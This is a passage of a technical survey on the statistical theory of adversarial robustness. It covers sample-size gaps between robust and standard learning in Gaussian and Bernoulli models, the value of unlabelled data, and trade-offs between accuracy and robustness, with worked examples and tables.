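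Averaging six examples reduces the noise in each weight to 2.68. This makes $\|w\|_1$ about 22,800 and $\|w\|_2$ about 286, so the adversarial risk is $\Phi(-2.29)$, or 1.1%. The classifier trained on six examples therefore does as well under attack as the one trained on a single example does without an attack. With unlimited data, the weights would approach $\mu$, and the adversarial risk would be far below one in a billion.

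### What the lower bound proves at this size

In this example, the lower bound does not rule out that another algorithm could succeed with a single training point. With the explicit constants that Schmidt and colleagues give, the bound applies when $n \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, and here the right-hand side is only 0.04.

The formula from the proof is sharper but does not help here either. With $n = 1$, it requires all 10,000 standard normal variables to be smaller than 1.66 in absolute value. Each variable meets this condition with probability 0.90, and all of them do with probability about $10^{-444}$.

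If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, the lower bound on the adversarial risk of a learner with one example stays below 1% until the dimension $d$ passes half a million, and reaches about 40% at a million. Even at a million dimensions, it gives no useful bound for a learner with two examples. The version with explicit constants rules out learning from a single example only once $d$ reaches about 26 million. By comparison, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

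The constants in the upper bound are just as loose. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the bound gives a sample size of 400, and it holds only if $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, or 0.31. With so little noise and a mean of all ones, the risk formula shows that one example is enough. The theorems establish how the sample size grows with $d$, but they are a poor guide to how many examples are needed for any particular dataset.

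The gap at $d = 10{,}000$ is nevertheless real. The proof above does not show it because it counts only the cases where the adversary can cancel $m$ completely, although partial cancellation also does damage. Bhagoji and co-authors later derived the exact lowest risk that any learner can achieve for each $n$, which is enough to show the gap. Given the sample, the learner faces a Gaussian problem with a known mean $m$, so the best classifier has the soft-thresholded weights from the previous section. The last column of the table shows this optimum for a mean drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the other columns are for the all-ones mean.

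| Examples | Standard risk, average as weights | Adversarial risk, average as weights | Lowest expected adversarial risk of any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 77% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 43% | 16% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 | below 0.001% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

No algorithm can get below 35% robust error from one example, and the best one needs about five examples to reach 1%. At a million dimensions, the best one needs about 15. The exact formula also shows that the logarithm in the lower bound cannot be removed for this prior. The best learner needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, because it puts its weight on the few coordinates where the estimate is larger than $\varepsilon$.

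### The Bernoulli model

The gap can disappear in the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. An unknown sign vector $\theta$ replaces the mean vector, and each coordinate $x_j$ equals $y\theta_j$ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$ and $-y\theta_j$ otherwise. When $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, the weights $w = yx$ from one example again give a standard risk of at most 1%.

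Linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack. For $\tau$ of order $d^{-1/4}$ and $\varepsilon$ below $3\tau$, a linear classifier has an expected adversarial risk close to one half unless $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$. This bound contains $d$ where the Gaussian bound has $\sqrt d$, but it is again at most about $\sqrt d$ because $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $d^{-1/4}$ here. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least one sixth, regardless of the sample size.

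The rounding step described earlier, called thresholding, makes the classifier non-linear and avoids all of this.

For example, when $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.076$, each coordinate agrees with the pattern 57.6% of the time. The linear classifier learned from one example has a standard risk of about 1%, but its adversarial risk is above 99% under an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With thresholding, the adversarial risk stays at about 1% for every $\varepsilon$ below one.

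The Gaussian and Bernoulli models are almost interchangeable for ordinary learning. Both have light tails, and in both a linear rule learns from one example. Yet the sample sizes they require for robust learning differ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. This was the first sign that the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution, including properties of it that are not apparent from ordinary learning. Non-linear classifiers have no advantage in the Gaussian model, where a linear classifier is optimal, but a learner with few examples needs one in the Bernoulli model to be robust.

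The general-purpose theory available at the time was too loose to show that robust learning needs more data than standard learning in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues checked the standard margin bounds, which limit a linear classifier's error based on how far the data lie from its boundary. In the Gaussian model, these bounds give a required sample size that grows with the dimension even without an adversary, although one example is enough in that case.

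### The 2018 experiments

To test whether real images behave the same way, Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits). Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They trained with projected gradient attacks of several strengths, tested each network against a 20-step attack, and kept the best accuracy for each combination of sample size and test $\varepsilon$.

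On all three datasets, models needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unperturbed images. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which had enough data for accuracy to level off. Accuracy on unperturbed images did so well before accuracy under attack.

These curves are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they show what one training method achieved and a lower bound applies to all methods. A better algorithm might have needed fewer images.

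The thresholding experiment was a sharper test because the theory predicted different outcomes for different datasets. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so the digits resemble the Bernoulli model. The researchers replaced the first layer of the network with two fixed channels that output $\max(x-\varepsilon, 0)$ and $\max(x-(1-\varepsilon), 0)$ for each pixel $x$. The first channel outputs zero for any black pixel that the adversary has brightened by up to $\varepsilon$.

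On MNIST, networks with the thresholding layer needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. Adding the layer, with no other change to the network or its training, gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. Both results agree with the theory. The original MNIST network could already have learned such filters, so the layer helped by restricting the functions the network could learn.

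Schmidt and colleagues also suggested two reasons the lower bound might not apply to photographs. The noise in real images could be much smaller relative to the signal than in their model. Also, the theorem averages over all mean vectors, so an algorithm could do well on the ones that occur in practice while failing on most others. Such an algorithm would need some prior information about the data, of the kind convolutional layers already supply for images.

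### Minimax rates for the Gaussian model

The 2018 theorems cover only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, spherical noise, a mean of length $\sqrt d$ and a fixed error target of 1%. Dan and colleagues removed these restrictions and studied the excess risk, which is the amount by which a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the lowest possible. Their result holds for any covariance $\Sigma$, which the learner need not know, and for attacks bounded in any norm.

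They measure the difficulty of a problem by its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

$$r = 2\sqrt{(\mu - z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)},$$

with $z$ as in the formula for the best weights, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$. The lowest possible adversarial risk is $\Phi(-r/2)$. Without an adversary, $z$ is zero and $r$ is the usual signal-to-noise ratio from statistics.

The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the sample, finds the corresponding $z$, and inserts the estimates into that formula. Dan and colleagues proved that its excess risk is at most of order

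$$e^{-r^2/8}\; r\; \frac dn .$$

They also proved a matching minimax lower bound. For any learner, there is a Gaussian problem with the same $r$ on which the learner's excess risk is of this order, up to factors that matter little when $r$ is large.

The lower bound comes from a reduction. For every ordinary Gaussian problem with ratio $r$, there is an adversarial problem with the same ratio that the adversary can turn into the ordinary one by shifting the data. A robust learner therefore cannot do better than the best ordinary learner at the same $r$. In this sense, the adversary's only effect is to bring the two class means closer together, and robust learning needs about as much data as ordinary learning with means that close.

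This damage can be slight or enormous. For $\ell_2$ attacks and noise of variance one, the adversary shortens the mean by $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the excess risk by roughly

$$\exp\left(\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2 - \tfrac12\varepsilon^2\right).$$

For a mean of length 6, this is a factor of 1.8 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 22,000 when $\varepsilon = 2$. The excess risk falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the sample must grow by the same factor to compensate.

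The rate $d/n$ is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ of Schmidt and colleagues because the two results describe different amounts of data. Dan and colleagues' guarantees hold as $n$ grows, and their learner must invert an estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible when $n$ is smaller than $d$. The six examples in 10,000 dimensions are far outside that range. In that case, the classes are so well separated that a crude estimate of the mean gives a risk of 1%, even though it is far from the best weights.

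*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) proves the $\sqrt d$ gap again under different conditions. It studies transformers with linear attention that classify a new input from labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. To come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible risk, such a model needs one example for ordinary prediction and order $\sqrt d$ examples for robust prediction, with no logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds.

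The mean again has a length of order $\sqrt d$, but the noise per coordinate no longer grows with $d$. An $\ell_2$ attack removes all but a constant length of the mean. A classifier whose weights make an angle $\alpha$ with the mean loses about a further $\tfrac12\alpha^2\|\mu\|_2$ of its margin. Because the attack leaves only a constant margin, this loss can be at most a constant, which requires $\alpha^2$ to be of order $1/\sqrt d$. The average of $n$ examples has $\alpha^2$ of order $1/n$, so $n$ must be of order $\sqrt d$. Ordinary prediction works with a much larger angle because the full margin is available.

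### Unlabelled data can fill the gap

These sample sizes are all for labelled examples. In 2019 several groups asked whether the extra examples needed for robust learning must be labelled. In the Gaussian model, the extra examples can be unlabelled.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, generalised the model so that ordinary learning takes $n_0$ labelled examples instead of one. They kept the mean at length $\sqrt d$ and set the noise so that $d/\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d/n_0}$. With labelled data only, a learner can reach an adversarial risk of 0.1% using at most $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times $n_0$ examples. By the argument of Schmidt and colleagues, any learner needs that many, up to a constant factor and a factor of $\log d$.

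Their alternative is self-training, an old method in which a classifier labels new data for its own use. The learner first averages the $n_0$ labelled examples as before. It then uses the resulting classifier to guess labels $\tilde y_i$ for $\tilde n$ unlabelled inputs, and takes the average of $\tilde y_i \tilde x_i$ as its final weights. Carmon and colleagues proved that

$$\tilde n \ge 288\,\varepsilon^2\, n_0\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

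unlabelled inputs bring the expected adversarial risk down to 0.1%, provided that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. This is 72 times the number in their guarantee for labelled data, but the factor does not grow with the dimension.

The method works even if some guesses are wrong. The final weights equal $\mu$ times the average of $\tilde y_i y_i$, plus averaged noise. The first average is positive whenever more guesses are right than wrong, and a positive multiple of $\mu$ defines the same classifier as $\mu$. Wrong guesses therefore shrink the $\mu$ term without changing its direction, while the noise shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows. In the 10,000-dimensional example, the classifier from one labelled example guesses about 99% of labels correctly, so six unlabelled inputs can usually replace the six labelled ones.

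This is consistent with the lower bound, which applies to the total number of inputs. Up to the logarithm, the learner still needs order $\sqrt d$ inputs to estimate $\mu$ accurately enough. Labels are needed only to tell $\mu$ from $-\mu$.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, separated these two jobs completely. Their learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. In the Gaussian model the two classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so this direction is close to the line through those points. The learner then uses one labelled example to determine which end is positive. They proved that order $d$ unlabelled inputs and a single label give an adversarial risk of at most 1% for $\varepsilon$ up to $\tfrac12$. Self-training requires fewer unlabelled inputs, with $\sqrt d$ in place of $d$.

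Zhai and colleagues also gave a reason to expect something similar beyond Gaussian data. An adversarial error occurs only if the classifier is wrong on the original input or changes its answer somewhere in the perturbation set. For any distribution, therefore,

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) \le \Pr\big[f(z)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } z\in U(x)\big] + \Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

The first term does not involve the label, so a learner can estimate and reduce it with unlabelled inputs. The inequality holds for any distribution but does not give the number of inputs needed. The theorem that one label is enough applies to the Gaussian model.

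Self-training needs much more data when some of the inputs are irrelevant. Carmon and colleagues considered a pool in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise. The number of relevant inputs then has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and the size of the whole pool by $1/\alpha^2$. If half the inputs are irrelevant, the pool has to be four times as large.

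For their experiments, they used a classifier to pick 500,000 images resembling CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images. This pool suited the method well because CIFAR-10 itself was selected from it. Self-training followed by adversarial training reached 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for the supervised method they built on. Self-training without adversarial training reached 96.4% accuracy on unperturbed images but 0% under attack, so the additional data alone did not make the network robust.

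On SVHN they removed the labels from 531,000 additional images. Adding these images to the 73,000 labelled ones raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points, and restoring their true labels added at most one more point. This is direct evidence that the gain came from the inputs, as the Gaussian theory predicts.

The Gaussian argument still motivates new training methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deep networks that rewards consistent predictions on altered versions of an image. To motivate it, they prove that order $\sqrt d$ unlabelled points close the gap in the Gaussian model, using the same two-stage average as Carmon and colleagues. However, they note that methods of this kind usually use altered copies of the labelled images as unlabelled points, because comparisons between training methods conventionally exclude additional data. The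 theorem assumes independent draws, whereas a copy contains the same noise as the original image, so averaging over copies would not remove that noise. The theorem therefore gives little support to the method as people use it, whatever its experimental results.

### The question about half-spaces

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap between ordinary and robust learning can be larger than $\sqrt d$ when a robust classifier exists, and which general properties of a distribution make robust learning hard.

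Schmidt and colleagues end their list of open problems by asking whether order $d$ examples are still enough to learn a half-space when an adversary can alter the test inputs. They knew of no earlier work on this question, which Cullina and colleagues took up the same year.

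## 2018 to 2022: the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Gaussian models

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. Robustness can also lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and for some distributions no amount of data prevents this. The best-known example is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Below, standard accuracy means one minus the standard risk, and adversarial accuracy means one minus the adversarial risk.

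### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In their construction, the two labels are equally likely. The first feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is normal with mean $\eta y$ and variance one, where $\eta$ is small.

A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which reduces this accuracy to 0.1%. The first feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so an attack with $\varepsilon < 1$ cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has accuracy $p$ with or without the attack.

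Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has adversarial accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% adversarial accuracy.

The proof considers an adversary who shifts every weak feature by $-2\eta y$ and leaves the first feature alone. After the attack, a positive example whose first feature is $+1$ has the same distribution as an unattacked negative example whose first feature is wrong. A classifier that answers $+1$ on such inputs therefore classifies the attacked positive examples correctly but misclassifies the unattacked negative ones. These inputs make up a fraction $p$ of the attacked positive examples and $1-p$ of the unattacked negative ones, a ratio of $p/(1-p)$. The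 other combinations of label and first feature give the same ratio or a smaller one, so adversarial accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error.

This argument requires a first feature that is sometimes wrong and an adversary who can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. It does not depend on a linear classifier or a finite sample, and the noise can follow any distribution as long as the two classes differ only by a shift in the mean. The normal distribution matters only for showing that the weak features together are very accurate, and many other distributions would also work for that.

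A second theorem shows that, for $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p \le 0.975$, a linear support vector machine fitted to the whole distribution has standard accuracy above 99% but adversarial accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial version of the same loss makes both accuracies equal to $p$.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

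### A purely Gaussian example

The same conflict appears when every feature is normally distributed. Suppose there are 401 features with unit variance, where the first has mean $y$ and the other 400 have mean $0.1y$, and the adversary can move each of the 401 by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The most accurate classifier uses the mean vector as its weights. Here $\|\mu\|_2^2 = 1 + 400 \times 0.01 = 5$ and $\|\mu\|_1 = 41$, so the Gaussian risk formula gives

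$$\Phi\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt5}\right) \approx 98.7\%, \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{5 - 0.2\times 41}{\sqrt5}\right) \approx 7.6\%$$

for standard and adversarial accuracy. The most robust classifier soft-thresholds the mean. This removes all 400 weak features, leaving a standard accuracy of $\Phi(1) \approx 84.1\%$ and an adversarial accuracy of $\Phi(0.8) \approx 78.8\%$. The table fixes the weight of the first feature at one and varies the weight of the others.

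| Weight on each weak feature | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 0.01 | 91.5% | 65.3% |
| 0.02 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 19.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.7% | 7.6% |

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial risk into the standard risk and a boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right about an input but wrong about some allowed perturbation of it. The most accurate classifier above has a standard risk of 1.3% and a boundary error of 91.1%, while the most robust one has 15.9% and 5.3%. The split holds for every distribution, but it doesn't imply that reducing one part must increase the other. The paper's training method, TRADES, minimises a weighted sum of surrogates for the two parts.

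The size of the conflict depends heavily on the attack. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the most accurate classifier has an adversarial accuracy of 90.6%. The most robust one has 91.6%, and its standard accuracy is only 0.3 points lower. Under an $\ell_2$ attack there is no conflict, because the mean vector gives the best weights for both standard and adversarial accuracy.

### Unequal classes and a third class

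Dobriban and colleagues showed that the agreement under $\ell_2$ attacks requires equally likely classes. Suppose that the positive class has probability $\pi$ and the noise is spherical with variance one. For $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|_2$, the best robust classifier answers $+1$ when

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)\mu\cdot x > \frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The direction of the weights is the same as without an adversary, but dividing by the factor on the left moves the threshold further from zero, as if the classes were more unequal than they are. When $\pi = \tfrac12$, the right-hand side is zero and the threshold does not change.

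They illustrate this with $\|\mu\|_2 = 1$, $\pi = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The threshold on $\mu\cdot x$ doubles from 0.69 to 1.39. By the risk formula, the standard risk rises from 11.2% to 13.7% and the adversarial risk falls from 20.8% to 18.6%. The increase in standard risk comes from the rare class, whose error rate on unperturbed inputs rises from 38% to 65%.

For any classifier in this model, some threshold on $\mu\cdot x$ does at least as well on both standard and robust risk. Varying the threshold therefore traces the whole trade-off curve, for neural networks as well as linear classifiers. Dobriban and colleagues found that the trade-off grows with class imbalance. This growth is limited because always predicting the more common class has a risk of $\pi$ with or without an attack, so the best robust classifier never has a standard risk above $\pi$.

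With three classes, a trade-off can arise even when all are equally likely. For example, if their means are at $-1$, 0 and 1 on a line, with unit variance and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the most accurate classifier assigns inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ to the middle class. Its standard risk is 41.1% and its adversarial risk is 61.4%. Never predicting the middle class raises the standard risk to 43.9% but lowers the adversarial risk to 51.6%.

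This happens because an interval narrower than $2\varepsilon$ protects none of the inputs inside it and takes space from the classes on either side. The best classifier under attack therefore gives the middle class either no interval or one wider than $2\varepsilon$, and a slight change in the class proportions can make that interval appear or vanish. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for classifiers that cut the line at two thresholds. They conjecture that such classifiers are optimal among all classifiers, but have proved it only when the middle class is sufficiently rare.

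### Attacks on the whole distribution

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, gave the adversary one budget for the whole distribution instead of one for each input. The adversary may replace the test distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$. This limits the root-mean-square distance that inputs move, so some inputs can move much further than $\varepsilon$ if others stay where they are. Mehrabi and colleagues derived trade-off curves for unlimited data and a fixed number of features.

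As with ordinary attacks, linear classifiers for two equally likely Gaussian classes face no trade-off if the adversary measures distance in $\ell_2$ and the noise is spherical, because the mean vector minimizes both risks.

In linear regression there is generally a trade-off even then. The adversarial risk of a weight vector $w$ is

$$\left(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot x)^2\big]} + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\right)^2 .$$

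When the labels are noisy, slightly shrinking the most accurate weights has almost no effect on the first term, which is at its minimum, but reduces the second in proportion to the shrinkage. In classification, shrinking all the weights together leaves the classifier unchanged, so this source of conflict between accuracy and robustness is absent.

Mehrabi and colleagues also computed approximate curves for a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, learning a quadratic function in ten dimensions. As the width grew from 250 to 1,000 units, both risks fell but the range of the trade-off did not shrink.

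### Low-dimensional structure

In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) asked whether the trade-off weakens when high-dimensional inputs depend on only a few hidden variables. Their inputs have the form $x = \varphi(Wz)$, where $z$ is a Gaussian vector of dimension $k$, $W$ is a matrix with $d > k$ rows, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate. The labels depend only on $z$.

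The key quantity is the smallest non-zero singular value of $W$, the least factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. If it is 10 and $\varphi$ is the identity, an adversary must move the input by at least 10 to make it look as though $z$ had moved by one unit. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that if this value grows fast enough with $d$, the most accurate classifier also approaches the lowest possible adversarial risk. They also constructed a classifier whose standard and adversarial risks stay a constant distance apart, so this condition does not make every classifier robust.

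How fast the singular value must grow depends on the norm of the attack. An $\ell_2$ attack of fixed size becomes harmless as the singular value grows. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can move all $d$ coordinates, so its $\ell_2$ length can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and the singular value must grow faster than $\sqrt d$. Repeating the same information does not achieve this. If each of the 401 features above appeared in a thousand identical copies, the adversary could shift all the copies together, and the table would be the same.

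Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels, have about 14 intrinsic dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 pixel values, have about 35. They fitted a mixture of low-rank Gaussian models to MNIST and generated new images from it, so they could compute the most accurate classifier exactly. The classifier's adversarial risk approached its standard risk as the ratio of pixels to rank grew. This supports the theory on data that resemble digits, but the images came from a Gaussian mixture.

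### When more data widens the gap

In some Gaussian models, more training data can widen the gap in standard accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one, although it might be expected to narrow it. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied such models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, as did Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*.

Both papers use the linear loss, $-y\,w\cdot x$, and limit each weight to the range from $-W$ to $W$. For each feature $j$, let $u_j$ be the average of $y_i x_{ij}$ over the training sample. Ordinary training sets the weight $w_j$ to $W$ if $u_j$ is positive and $-W$ if it is negative. Adversarial training minimises $-u_j w_j + \varepsilon|w_j|$, which gives the same weight if $|u_j| > \varepsilon$ and zero if $|u_j| < \varepsilon$.

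When the true mean of a feature is smaller than $\varepsilon$, $u_j$ can still exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude by chance in a small sample. It usually has the right sign, so the robust model gets some use from the feature. With more data, $u_j$ settles near the true mean and the model drops the feature. The table gives the average weight on one feature with mean 1, noise of standard deviation 2 and $W = 1$. Here this weight is also the average margin on unperturbed test data.

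| Examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 0.9$ | Adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues proved that if $\varepsilon$ exceeds every feature mean, the gap in standard loss between the two models grows with each added example. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every mean, the gap first widens and then narrows to zero. The gap widens for longer as $\varepsilon$ approaches the mean. For $\varepsilon = 0.9$ in the table, their theorem guarantees that the gap keeps widening up to 18 examples.

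Min and colleagues considered the standard loss of the robust model by itself and reported three regimes. More data always lowers the loss when the adversary is weak, but eventually raises it when $\varepsilon$ is larger than every feature mean. When $\varepsilon$ is just below the means, they reported that the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added.

The middle regime does not follow from the training problem as Chen and colleagues define it. When $\varepsilon$ is below the mean, each added example raises the probability that $u_j$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers the probability that it is below $-\varepsilon$, so the expected loss can only fall. The loss would rise temporarily if features with $|u_j| < \varepsilon$ had a weight of $W$ with the wrong sign instead of a weight of zero. The limiting gaps that Chen and colleagues state also correspond to this reversed weight,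 but it cannot be the minimiser because its training loss is higher than that of a zero weight. Using a zero weight halves their gap at every sample size, but the gap still widens and narrows in the same pattern.

The linear loss measures average margin, not accuracy, but the same mechanism can affect accuracy. In the 401-feature example, the most robust classifier has a standard accuracy 14.6 points lower than the most accurate one, and more data cannot close that gap.

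Min and colleagues also constructed a two-dimensional model for classification error itself. It has $N$ columns, each with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$, and the classifier is a step-shaped boundary. Where the training data allow several boundaries, the learner picks the one closest to height zero. A boundary at height zero classifies every point correctly. If $\varepsilon$ is more than $2\mu$, protecting a positive training point pushes the boundary below the negative point in the same column. Each newly sampled column therefore adds an error, and standard accuracy falls from 100% towards 50%. More data hurts here partly because the learner's default boundary is already correct.

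### Classes that lie far apart

None of these trade-offs can hold for every distribution. If any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the classifier that assigns each point to the class of the nearest possible input has perfect standard and adversarial accuracy. An attack moves an input at most $\varepsilon$, so the input stays within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other. A trade-off remains possible even for separated data when the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as the half-spaces, because that family may not contain this classifier.

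Gaussian classes are never separated in this way. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes are separated. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The table shows the smallest distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the classes in the ImageNet photograph collection.

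| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Usual $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than $2\varepsilon$. The figures exclude a few training images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet that were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and attributed it to current training methods. They noted that the construction of Tsipras and colleagues requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means of the weak features, whereas the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

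They also acknowledged that distances within a finite dataset do not prove that the underlying distributions are separated. In a sample of 50,000 points from the 401-feature Gaussian distribution, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 2.8 apart, or 14 times $\varepsilon$. The corresponding ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 7. The Gaussian sample would therefore pass the test by a wider margin than CIFAR-10, although no classifier for its distribution is both accurate and robust. In high dimension, points are far apart whether or not the classes overlap, so the measurements are weak evidence that photographs have no trade-off.

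Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, because small pixel changes rarely alter what a person sees in a photograph. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied to this argument that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use fragile features that people ignore.

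The trade-off also depends on how robustness is defined. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes perturbations that change the true class from those that do not, and attributes some contradictory claims in the literature to differing definitions. In the 401-feature example, the attack usually turns an input into one that more probably belongs to the other class. The most accurate classifier then gives the more probable label for the altered input, but this counts as an error because the adversarial risk uses the original label. If the classifier were instead compared with the most probable label at the altered input, there would be no error and no trade-off.

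### Trade-offs from finite samples

A learner with limited data may not find an accurate and robust classifier even if one exists. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in linear regression without noise, where the true weights have zero standard error and zero adversarial error. Their learner has more parameters than examples and picks the weights of smallest $\ell_2$ norm that fit the data exactly.

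The simplest example has three features and one training input, $(0,0,1)$. The true weights are $(1,0,\theta_3)$, and ordinary training gives $(0,0,\theta_3)$. The input $(1,1,0)$ is then added with its correct label, 1, to stand for the extra examples that adversarial training produces. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\theta_3)$. The error on the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong.

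If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the standard error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$, so it rises whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, one correctly labelled extra example raises it from 1 to 2.75. The problem disappears once the training inputs span the whole space, because the data then determine every weight.

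The same paper proves that a form of self-training removes this trade-off in noiseless linear regression. The method uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's, and it achieves the lowest possible adversarial error without raising the standard error. On CIFAR-10, self-training with extra unlabelled images lowered both errors compared with plain adversarial training, at every size of labelled training set.

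Experiments have given conflicting results on the effect of more labelled data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard error between adversarially trained and ordinary networks shrank with more data, as a finite-sample explanation predicts. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it once there was enough data. Neither trend establishes what would happen with unlimited data.

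The training results of Yang and colleagues also suggest that data was limited or poorly used. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had the same 50-point gap between training and test accuracy under attack that Schmidt and colleagues had found. For TRADES on SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly disables units during training, cut the corresponding gap from 33 points to 8. Standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the apparent trade-off came from the training method. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout slightly reduced robustness.

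*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can be hard to learn even when one exists and ordinary learning is easy. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of distributions, each of which has a classifier with perfect adversarial accuracy. One coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so ordinary learning needs only a linear rule. If an adversary can reverse that sign, a robust learner has to predict the label from the other coordinates, and learning to do so may take far more data.

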